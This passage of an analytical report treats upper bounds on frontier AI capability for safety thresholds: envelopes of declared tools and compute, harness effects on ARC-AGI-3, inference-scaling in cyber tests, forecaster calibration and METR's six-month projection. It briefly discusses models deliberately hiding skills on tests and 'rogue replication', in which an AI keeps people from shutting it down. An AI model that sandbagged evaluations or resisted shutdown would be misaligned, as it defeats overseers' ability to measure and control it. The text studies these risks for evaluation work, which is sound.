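A new model that scored 40 on the routine test would have an upper limit of about 55 on the intensive one, before any allowance for sampling error in the 40. The calculation needs paired results for many models, but few such results are public. Those that are, such as the 42% and 78% on CORE-Bench, may be unrepresentative, since people are more likely to publicise a surprising jump than a negligible one. The calculation also assumes that the new model resembles the earlier ones, which may not be true if it was trained in a new way.

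The gain from methods that nobody has invented yet is harder to estimate. An analyst could measure how much old models' scores rose in the year or two after release as users found better techniques. But users move on to newer models and stop improving the old ones, so the recorded gains are smaller than continued effort would have produced. Methods also spread from one model to the next, so 20 models improved by the same technique are closer to one observation than to 20.

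A model either hides a skill or does not, so a bell curve cannot represent deliberate underperformance. An analyst can only assign it a probability, and the risk cannot be lower than that probability. Suppose the developer allows at most a 2% chance that the model is above the threshold, and sees a 3% chance that it is hiding a skill that would put it there. The model then fails the 2% rule whatever it scored, and running more of the same tests will not help. Only evidence about concealment, such as fine-tuning on correct answers that leaves the score unchanged, can lower the 3% estimate.

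## Bounds that hold only for stated tools and compute

A developer cannot test a model with every tool that anyone might build for it, or with unlimited computing power. It can state the tools and compute for which it claims an upper bound, test within those limits and try to keep users inside them. The claim is then a conditional bound, and the stated limits are its declared envelope. In symbols:

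P(C(m, a, b, t) > θ for some a in A, b ≤ B, t in T) ≤ d

The probability that capability C exceeds threshold θ is at most d for model m, tools in set A, inference compute (the computation spent when a model runs) up to B, and period T.

- m is one exact version of a model, including its safeguards. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that both models solved its hardest simulated network attack in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled. A bound for the public versions could be lower, but only for as long as the safeguards hold.
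- A lists the tools, access and permissions, including the software around the model and whether several copies may work together.
- B needs a unit. A cap of 32 million tokens per attempt is much looser than the same cap per user.
- T has a start and an end date.
- d is the uncertainty that remains after testing, including doubt about whether the testers drew out the model's best performance within these conditions.

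The words "for some" mean that the bound covers the best combination of tools and compute, not a typical one. If a developer tests ten sets of tools separately and estimates that each has a 0.2% chance of taking the model over the threshold, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 2%.

The probability d applies only inside the envelope. Let r be the chance that the conditions fail during the period, and e the chance that the model is above the threshold if they do. The overall chance of exceeding the threshold is then at most d + r·e. If d is 1%, the chance that someone steals the model is 5%, and the chance that it exceeds the threshold once stolen is 40%, the bound is 1% + 5% × 40% = 3%. Halving d with more tests lowers the bound only to 2.5%, whereas better security that cuts the chance of theft to 2% lowers it to 1.8%.

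### The vehicle that drives itself only in good weather

Makers of automated vehicles also limit their safety claims to declared conditions, called the operational design domain: the roads, weather and light in which the vehicle may drive itself. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides this domain into situations. Combining rain or no rain, low or high wind, and day or night gives eight situations. For each one, engineers state their assumptions and estimate how likely a component, such as a pedestrian detector, is to work safely.

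An overall failure rate can be low even when the rate in one situation is high. If a detector fails 10% of the time in heavy rain and 0.5% of the time otherwise, and heavy rain makes up 5% of driving, its overall failure rate is about 1%. Herd and colleagues therefore track the uncertainty separately for each situation, as 2/(n + 2) for n observations of success or failure. After 98 observations on dry days, the uncertainty for dry days is 2%. For a situation that nobody has observed, it is still 100%, however much the vehicle has driven on dry days. Similarly, a million uses of an AI model with ordinary tools provide little evidence of what it can do with a new tool.

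The comparison fails when Herd and colleagues combine the situations, because they weight each by how often it occurs. That makes sense for weather, but attackers choose their conditions, so a bound against misuse has to use the worst situation in the envelope. A vehicle can also stop when it starts to rain. A developer can similarly cut off access to a model on its own servers, but not to one that people run on their own computers.

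### Two scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. It scores a model by how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026 its organisers tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (a harness is the software that connects a model to the games). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs at each level of reasoning effort.

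| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, score | Provider Adapter harness, score | Standard harness, rounded cost | Provider Adapter harness, rounded cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
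| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of losing them. If the threshold had been 80%, the Standard result would have suggested a margin of 17 points, but the model was 20 points above the threshold.

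More reasoning could not make up for the weaker harness. The better harness was cheaper at every level of effort and used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both solved. A developer who limited only compute would therefore have missed the whole effect, so an envelope has to specify A and B separately.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the 25 public games with the official harness and 38.3% with two settings OpenAI already used in its own products. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for the same model on the same games, more than six times its score with the official harness.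 NVIDIA's harness gave it a long-term memory and instructions for building a working model of each game.

ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all customers, but not harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That rule is fair for comparing models, but a safety bound needs to include purpose-built tools, because an attacker who wants to break into a particular kind of system will build them.

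If the stated tools include running code, they also include every tool the model can write. When ARC Prize let Astra run code in a third harness, Astra wrote its own maze, combat and patrol solvers for one game.

### Whether the curves level off

Testers can check whether a compute limit matters by plotting success against the number of tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens.

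In November 2025 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks with 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest budget it had used until then. It also calculated the time horizon at smaller budgets, counting unfinished runs as failures, and found only a modest gain beyond 5 million tokens. METR tried two other harnesses, and both seemed to do worse than its own. With OpenAI's Codex software, the estimated 50% horizon was under an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in the main test. For these tasks, METR had some evidence that a larger budget or a common alternative harness would not have raised the estimate much.

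By contrast, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular, reports that success rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, also from AISI, gives a test for levelling off. It takes the gain over the last doubling of the budget and converts it into points per tenfold increase:

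g = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

The researchers treat a curve as having levelled off if g is below 1. A model that scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 62% at 50 million has a g of 2/0.301 = 6.6, so it is still improving. On 71 cyber challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently because it could not get any further and Claude Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the steps. An AISI test of an earlier version of Mythos Preview had found it still improving at 100 million.

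Results in other subjects were mixed. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but going from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit.

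Task length matters too. AISI found that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Very few of METR's tasks were longer than 20 hours, so its flat curve is weak evidence about work that takes weeks. METR's model was also older than the best ones AISI tested, and newer models gain more from large budgets.

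For the best models in AISI's cyber tests, the 80% time horizon was about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. AISI keeps the smaller cap for its trend because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon, and it acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do. A cap that works for comparing models can therefore be far too low for an upper bound.

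Irregular's way of choosing a budget has a similar drawback. Irregular picks the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. That budget is sensible for a customer, but an attacker who badly wants one success may pay for much longer runs.

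### Assumptions to declare and justify

Even when a developer enforces a token cap, a claim of safety based on test results still depends on assumptions the developer cannot enforce. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should make developers publish those assumptions, justify them and submit the justifications to outside experts. They list ten assumptions, three about existing models and seven about future ones, and consider them easier to justify for misuse by people than for harm a model might cause on its own. The table gives the three for existing models and the first for future ones.

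| Assumption | Can developers justify it for misuse? | For a model acting on its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have considered every route to harm | Perhaps, with expert help | Much harder, since a model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the proxy tasks would fail the dangerous task | Perhaps | No clear way |
| Testers have drawn out the model's full ability | Perhaps, if they have more access than users | No clear way |
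| Testers have considered every route open to the next models | Perhaps later, but not yet | Not feasible |

Two more assumptions about future models raise the same questions about proxy tasks and full ability, but for precursors, the simpler skills that should appear before a dangerous one. A developer must also assume that the precursors do appear first, and that the gap in training compute between them and the dangerous skill is large enough for testers to notice the precursors in time. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can rigorously justify either of these two assumptions at present. They are more hopeful that evaluators can track everything that goes into a better model, if developers report honestly. The last assumption is that forecasts of future capability are accurate, and in 2024 Barnett and Thiergart saw no track record to support it.

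They would halt development of high-risk systems unless the systems' assumptions hold with very high probability. They also think many assumptions cannot yet be justified, so this would stop much frontier development. Developers and regulators could adopt the disclosure rule without accepting the halt.

METR came close to this kind of disclosure when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It published a table of the assumptions behind its conclusions, with OpenAI's assurance on each. These included assurances that OpenAI had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. It also listed what it had not assessed, including misuse and persuasion, and made its six-month projection conditional on there being no major breakthrough or unusually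 large increase in compute. Readers can see which statements the bound depends on but cannot check them.

Limiting a bound to stated tools and compute makes some of its assumptions easier to defend. For example, a developer may be able to show that users of its own service can attach only the tools it has tested, even though it cannot show that nobody will ever invent a better harness.

### How an envelope fails

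If someone steals the weights, none of the developer's limits apply. The thief chooses the tools and the token budget, and can fine-tune the model, which makes it a different m. Publishing the weights has the same effect, except that the developer knows in advance. For an open model, A has to include anything that users could attach, and B has to be what the richest likely attacker could spend. OpenAI tried to test gpt-oss under such conditions before release, using malicious fine-tuning.

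Third-party tools can take a model outside the conditions a bound was stated for, even if the developer changes nothing. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3. NVIDIA reports that its own agent system raised the model's score from a baseline of 30% to 100%. This is the company's own result on a benchmark it wanted to solve, so it may overstate what the system would add on other tasks. But customers who can call a model from their own software can build such a system, unless the developer controls the software too.

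Agents working together can get around a per-agent cap. A hundred agents with 32 million tokens each have 3.2 billion between them. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* reports that the best published ARC-AGI-3 score before its own came from six specialised agents sharing one working model of the game. For some tasks, separate attempts are less of a worry than cooperation. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, dividing a fixed budget among several independent attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the model works step by step in a persistent environment, as it would in a cyberattack. The paper did not test agents that share their findings.

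Falling prices matter when a developer has assumed that nobody would pay for more than B. In AISI's tests with Irregular, a run of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so 32 million cost about $6.40. Suppose the price per token falls tenfold each year. The same $6.40 buys 320 million tokens a year later and 3.2 billion after two years. If a developer expects an attacker to spend S dollars per attempt, at a current price of c dollars per token, the budget to test for a period of Y years is:

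B = (S/c) × 10^Y

For $100 per attempt and a period of six months, S/c is 500 million tokens and 10^0.5 is 3.16. B is therefore about 1.6 billion tokens, over 30 times the 50 million in AISI's tests. Most of the difference comes from the $100, because a determined attacker could easily afford more than the tested budgets even at today's prices.

How much the extra tokens would add is uncertain. AISI illustrates the danger with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is about 18 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so if the trend continued, the money that buys a 30% chance today would buy a 48% chance a year later. The gains must shrink as the success rate nears 100%, and they may shrink sooner. Still, AISI cites a test in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding software that earlier models could not.

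The tenfold rate is only an assumption, and the seller of a closed model can keep its price unchanged. A token cap that the seller enforces also holds at any price. Cheaper tokens let users exceed the envelope if they run the model themselves or if cost was the only limit.

### Monitoring and re-testing

A developer that relies on a conditional bound has to keep checking that the conditions hold. For a model on its own servers, it can log which tools users attach and how many tokens they use. It should total the tokens across cooperating agents and linked accounts, since a person can split a large job into small ones. If use goes beyond the tested range, the developer can lower the token cap or withdraw a tool until it has tested the new conditions.

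The developer cannot learn from logs what outsiders could do with a tool that few users have tried yet. It can check by running a small, fixed set of tasks with each important new harness. If the score rises by more than the original margin allowed for, the developer has to repeat the full test. The small set may also be worth running after changes that look minor, since OpenAI tripled its ARC-AGI-3 score by changing two settings.

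The end date should follow from how far the testers went beyond present use. If they tested with ten times the compute that attackers can now afford, and prices fall tenfold a year, the allowance lasts one year. If they tested with only twice as much, it lasts log₁₀(2) = 0.30 years, or less than four months.

Testing at large token budgets is expensive. Five attempts at each of 100 tasks cost about $5,000 at 50 million tokens per attempt, but about $160,000 at 1.6 billion. AISI is therefore trying to forecast performance at high budgets from cheaper runs, and to define the smallest budget at which the range of tasks a model can solve stops growing. Such a forecast would again carry the risks of extending a fitted curve beyond its data, so some full-length runs would still be needed as a check.

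Monitoring and re-testing do not help much after a theft, which the developer may not notice. The probability r has to include undetected thefts, and the developer's security team has to estimate it, because no test of the model can measure it.

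## Do forecasters underestimate the upper tail of benchmark progress?

Developers planning for future models can ask forecasters what to expect. Forecasters combine fitted trends with judgement about what laboratories will do next, and many give a range of outcomes with probabilities. A safety margin could use the upper end of that range as a prediction limit. Benchmark scores have often risen faster than forecasters expected, so the forecast ranges may be too low, too narrow or both.

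### How to test an upper tail

A forecaster's 90th percentile is the level she thinks the result has a 10% chance of exceeding. She is calibrated if events happen as often as her probabilities imply, so results should exceed her 90th percentile about one time in ten and her median about half the time. To check this, an analyst finds the percentile of her forecast at which each result fell. Over many forecasts, those percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100.

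A result above a forecaster's median is much weaker evidence of overconfidence than a result above their 90th percentile. Results exceed a calibrated forecaster's median 50% of the time and their 90th percentile 10% of the time. If the rates for an overconfident forecaster are 60% and 30%, a result above the median multiplies the odds that a forecaster is overconfident by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a result above the 90th percentile multiplies them by 0.3/0.1 = 3.

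A forecaster can also have poor medians but a sound upper limit. If five independent results all fall at the 70th percentile of her forecasts, her medians are probably too low, because a calibrated forecaster would see all five land above the median only one time in 32. But a developer who planned for her 90th percentile would have had enough margin every time.

Testing whether forecasters underestimate the upper tail takes many results. An analyst needs roughly 70 independent forecasts to distinguish a true exceedance rate of 20% from the 10% expected at the 90th percentile. This assumes a test that wrongly flags a calibrated forecaster 5% of the time and catches a faulty one 80% of the time. Under the same assumptions, distinguishing 4% from 2% at the 98th percentile, which a developer following a 2% rule would use, takes about 390, more than any published set of AI forecasts contains.

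### The tournament of 2022

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade each other. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of these 38 concerned AI performance, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

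| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The MATH score fell at the superforecasters' 91st percentile (100 minus 9.3) only if 9.3% was the probability they gave to a score at least as high as the one reached. The institute's summary does not define the range of scores that counts as "the achieved outcomes". If the institute had divided the scale into bins, and superforecasters had given 9.3% to the bin that contained the result and 15% to all higher bins, the result would lie between their 76th and 85th percentiles, below their 90th. The olympiad figure is less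 ambiguous, because forecasters gave a year for the first gold medal and there was little time before 2025 for an earlier one.

The participants' forecasts for MATH and MMLU were distributions over a continuous score, so the scorers may have had to estimate the values between the stated percentiles. NOAA warns of the same problem in weather forecasting, where scoring from a few selected percentiles requires assumptions about the values between and beyond them. Averaging a group's forecasts adds another uncertainty. If nine forecasters give an outcome a 2% chance and one gives it 75%, the average is 9.3%, although nearly everyone thought the outcome very unlikely.

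If the figures are probabilities of doing at least this well, results exceeded the superforecasters' 90th percentile on three of the four questions. If the forecasts were calibrated and independent, the chance of three or more such results would be about 0.4%. Only the olympiad result exceeded the experts' 90th percentile, and under the same assumptions the chance of at least one such result in four would be 34%. All four results were above both groups' medians. On this reading, the results are considerable evidence against the superforecasters' upper tail but only slight evidence against the experts'.

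The same groups were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected plants to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the plants captured 0.01 million. The institute also found that individual forecasters did no better than two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Forecasters' general caution about change helped them on many of the 38 questions, but it makes their forecasts less accurate when a benchmark is rising quickly.

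### Earlier misses on MATH and MMLU

An earlier set of MATH and MMLU forecasts had done worse than the tournament's. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared them with the scores of June 2022. The forecasters had expected 12.7% on MATH, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they had expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far upper tail of the forecast distributions.

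Part of the error came from bad luck, since the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts resolved, and part from Hypermind's interface, which limited how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought a wider range might have covered the MMLU result, but gave a 90% chance that the MATH result would still have exceeded his 95th percentile. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without that limit. The 2022 result was already at the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

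The forecasts for the other two benchmarks in the contest did not fail in this way. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast in recognising actions in videos and somewhat slower in classifying images altered to fool the model, but both results fell within ranges to which the forecasters had given a reasonable probability.

A year later, Steinhardt's own forecasts did well. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH result of June 2023 fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. The forecasting website Metaculus did slightly better, but the new MMLU result was again far outside Hypermind's distribution. Some forecasters were now too bullish on MATH. In Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the crowd median was 76.3% and the lower quartile was 70.7%, but the question resolved at 69.6%.

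Steinhardt also looked at the 2022 tournament's upper limits before the results were in. In their first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, although the Minerva model had raised the record from 7% to 50% in July 2022. Their later forecasts were higher. Steinhardt's median for 2024 was almost the same as the tournament experts' (80.7% against 80%), but his 95th percentile was higher (97.5% against 95%). He attributed the difference to practice, because most novices make their 95% intervals too narrow.

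The broadest early evidence comes from a Metaculus forecasting tournament with prize money. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) calculated the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each of 69 questions resolved. Across all the questions, the percentiles were consistent with an even spread. When the questions were split by subject, however, forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of new research papers.

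The even spread is weaker evidence about the tails than it seems. Prieto used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the share of results below each percentile and the share expected there. With 69 questions, the test rejects an even spread at the usual 5% level only if that gap exceeds about 16 percentage points. If a quarter of results had fallen below the forecasters' 10th percentile, the 15-point gap would have passed.

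Prieto did find a fault at the lower end. When a result fell below the forecast median, it fell below the 10th percentile more than half the time, compared with one time in five for calibrated forecasts. This suggests that forecasters' ranges were too narrow, which is a different fault from pessimism about AI. Ranges that are too narrow miss in both directions, and results exceed their upper limits when progress happens to be fast.

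### The 2025 survey

Forecasters did much better on benchmarks in a survey that the website AI Digest ran at the start of 2025. Participants predicted the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of the year, as well as AI companies' revenue and other outcomes. Epoch AI published an analysis of the 421 responses. Participants could add an 80% interval to each forecast, and the last column gives the share of those intervals that contained the result.

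| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
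| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |

On the five benchmarks, the forecasters' intervals contained the result 81% of the time on average, almost exactly as often as they should. This is good evidence against the claim that forecasters always set their tails too low. But each question's figure is the share of people who covered a single result, so 130 people who all miss Cybench for the same reason count as one miss.

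The Cybench result should worry a developer most, since Cybench is the only one of the five benchmarks that tests hacking. The median forecast was 20 points too low. Thirty per cent of the intervals missed the result, and if most of them missed because the result was too high, up to three times as many respondents as expected set their 90th percentile too low. From the reasons respondents gave, Epoch AI guessed that the forecasts were low because some respondents had not extended the existing trend and some expected laboratories to hide high scores for fear of scrutiny.

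Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high in 2025, which it did. Events with a 30% chance happen often, so this is a poor test of whether forecasters underestimate the upper tail.

The survey's medians depend on who answered it. Half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were much more bullish than the public and probably the 2022 superforecasters. Even so, bullishness did not produce uniformly high forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the project's staff, who expect rapid progress, did relatively well on Cybench but were too optimistic on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench.

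In April 2025, the same group, the AI Futures Project, had published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI progress accelerates sharply during 2027. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with what happened and found that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

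The group got the 65% by averaging across several categories, so that seven predictions about computing power did not dominate the other eight. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave 75%, and their median was 84%. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central version of the scenario's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of a curve the group originally published, which contained an error. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

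*AI 2027* described a single path, so nobody can test its 90th percentile. Its record shows that people trying to imagine a fast future can overestimate benchmark progress. But revenue exceeded even this scenario's projection, so a fast scenario is not a reliable upper bound.

### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters several times a year. In its April and May 2026 survey, the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The best published figure was already 3.1 hours on 8 May.

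A further rise of 10% would reach the median forecast. At one doubling every four months, that takes about 16 days, and the forecast had nearly eight months left to run, so the median will almost certainly prove too low. METR's June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were too uncertain to confirm this. If the trend continued, the horizon would be about 12 hours at the end of the year. That could be above or below the experts' 90th percentile, depending on how wide their ranges were, so the panel's forecast is so far evidence only about the central estimate.

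In an earlier wave of the panel, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did, reversing the pattern of 2022. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat a human baseline at forecasting by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. One superforecaster cautioned that with enough evaluations, some system would eventually pass the mark by chance. Anyone who forecasts a record therefore has to allow for the number of attempts.

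### How far the pattern is systematic

The misses are not independent, because a single advance, such as training models to reason step by step, can raise scores on mathematics, exams and reading together. If the errors on the four AI questions of 2022 have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent questions. In the extreme case, where one cause decides all four, a calibrated forecaster's limits would all fail together 10% of the time, and the 0.4% calculated above would not apply. The 2021 and 2022 forecasts also overlap, since both covered MATH and MMLU.

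People also choose which benchmarks to forecast, and they tend to choose new ones on which models do badly and developers want to do better. MATH looked so far out of reach that at least one person told Steinhardt's group the dataset was pointless. Scores on such benchmarks can rise very quickly. OpenAI's o3 raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25% within a month of the benchmark's release. Forecasts about these benchmarks therefore overstate how often AI in general surprises forecasters. The selection may still be appropriate for setting a safety margin, because the dangerous skills that matter for a threshold are often ones that models have only begun to acquire.

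The rules of a forecasting question can also leave out progress. Soon after the June 2023 deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH when it could run code, a result that some versions of the question excluded. The RE-Bench result for 2025 came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thought that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. The recorded score can therefore fall below a forecast's upper limit even when the best attainable performance, which the safety margin has to cover, was above that limit.

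Benchmark saturation makes forecasters' upper tails look better calibrated than they are. If 5% of a benchmark's questions have wrong answers in the key, no model scores much above 95% without cheating, so scores will never exceed a 90th percentile forecast of 96%, however capable models become. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected SWE-bench Verified to approach its ceiling of about 90%. Epoch AI found that all the models it had run had together solved 87% of the problems, so one system would have had to solve more than all of them combined to reach the median forecast of 88%.

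The clearest failure in the 2025 survey was on revenue, which has no ceiling. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The survey also gave an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Tripling the outdated baseline gives $14 billion and tripling the correct one gives $19 billion, so the error in the baseline explains only part of the gap to the actual $30.4 billion. Time horizons are also unbounded and grow exponentially, so revenue is a better guide than most benchmarks to how time-horizon forecasts might fail.

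Between 2021 and 2025, generalist forecasters' medians underestimated progress on mathematics and knowledge benchmarks consistently enough to call the error systematic. Their upper tails were clearly too low in 2022 and probably too low again in the tournament, but this evidence comes from a few related questions. For experts and the self-selected forecasters of 2025, the evidence does not establish a general fault in the upper tail. It does show that errors can be large on the questions most closely related to danger and on quantities without a ceiling, and a developer cannot know in advance whether the errors will be large in a given year.

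### Widening the tails by past misses

An analyst who distrusts a forecaster's range can widen it to match the forecaster's record. Suppose results have exceeded the forecaster's 90th percentile 25% of the time instead of 10%, and the errors follow a bell curve around a sound median. The stated 90th percentile was then actually a 75th percentile. On a bell curve, the 75th percentile is 0.67 standard deviations above the median and the 90th is 1.28, so the analyst should multiply the stated limit's distance from the median by 1.28/0.67, or about 1.9. A forecast with a median of 50% and a 90th percentile of 60% would get a new 90th percentile of 69%.

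If the forecaster gave only a median, the analyst can build the range from the misses themselves. Percentage scores need a scale without a ceiling, such as log-odds. On that scale, the 2025 survey missed by −0.55 on SWE-bench Verified, +1.03 on Cybench, +0.57 on OSWorld and +0.03 on FrontierMath, where a positive number means that the result was above the forecast. The mean is 0.27 and the standard deviation is 0.68, so the 95% prediction limit for the next miss is:

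0.27 + 2.353 × 0.68 × √(1 + 1/4) = 2.06

A median forecast of 60% has log-odds of 0.41. Adding 2.06 gives 2.47, or a score of 92%. In 2022, the forecast for MATH was 12.7% and the actual score was 50.3%, a miss of 1.94 on this scale, so the limit would just have covered it. But if the analyst adds that miss to the four, the limit for a 60% forecast rises to 96%. The limit is rough because one old result can move it this much, and a limit of 96% rules out very little.

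Four misses from a single year are also a poor sample, because they share whatever made that year fast or slow. Treating each year as one observation would be better, but it leaves the analyst with only a handful. Steinhardt suggests a different kind of allowance, which leaves room for causes of improvement that the forecaster has not listed. In his 2022 forecast for MATH, he listed the likely sources of improvement, and most of them happened, but he forgot that larger models would also train on more data.

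The AI Futures Project corrects its forecasts in both directions by measuring how fast events have moved relative to its scenario and adjusting the rest of the timeline. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rapid acceleration that it placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. This is a reasonable way to revise a central estimate but a riskier way to set an upper limit, because a slow year would narrow the safety margin. A developer that narrowed its margin after the disappointing benchmark scores of 2025 would have done so before the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic.

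## METR's six-month upper projection for OpenAI's models

An analyst can also calculate an upper limit from past measurements instead of forecasters' ranges. METR did this in November 2025, when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shortly before release. METR put the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and then estimated how far OpenAI might get in the next six months. It looked ahead because the two dangers it was studying could arise inside a company before any release. One was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast. The other was "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires the resources it needs to run and keeps people from shutting it down.

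### From one measurement to a bound

METR calculated its bound in three steps:

1. It used a bootstrap with several levels. As METR (2026) describes the method, the analyst redraws families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve. Each redrawn sample gave a growth rate for OpenAI's time horizons over the past years and a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
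2. It extended each sample's horizon forward at that sample's growth rate, but started the clock 60 days early, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in-house before the release.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of all the projected horizons.

Suppose one sample gives a horizon of 4 hours and a doubling time of 150 days. The release on 19 November was 162 days before the end of April, and the early start adds 60 days. The total of 222 days is 1.48 doublings, which gives a projected horizon of 11.2 hours. Across all samples, the 97.5th percentile for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon. METR thought most other ways of extending the trend would give less than 20 hours, and it used 20 hours as its conservative bound.

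A sample with many easy tasks raises the horizons of all the models together, so the starting point can be very uncertain while the growth rate is less so. Combining the highest plausible starting point with the highest plausible growth rate would give a larger figure than drawing both from the same sample.

The percentile covers uncertainty about the tasks, the attempts and the past growth rate, but not the scatter of individual models around a trend. It is therefore closer to a confidence limit on the trend than to a prediction limit for OpenAI's next model. A model half a doubling above the projected path would reach 19 hours instead of 13.4.

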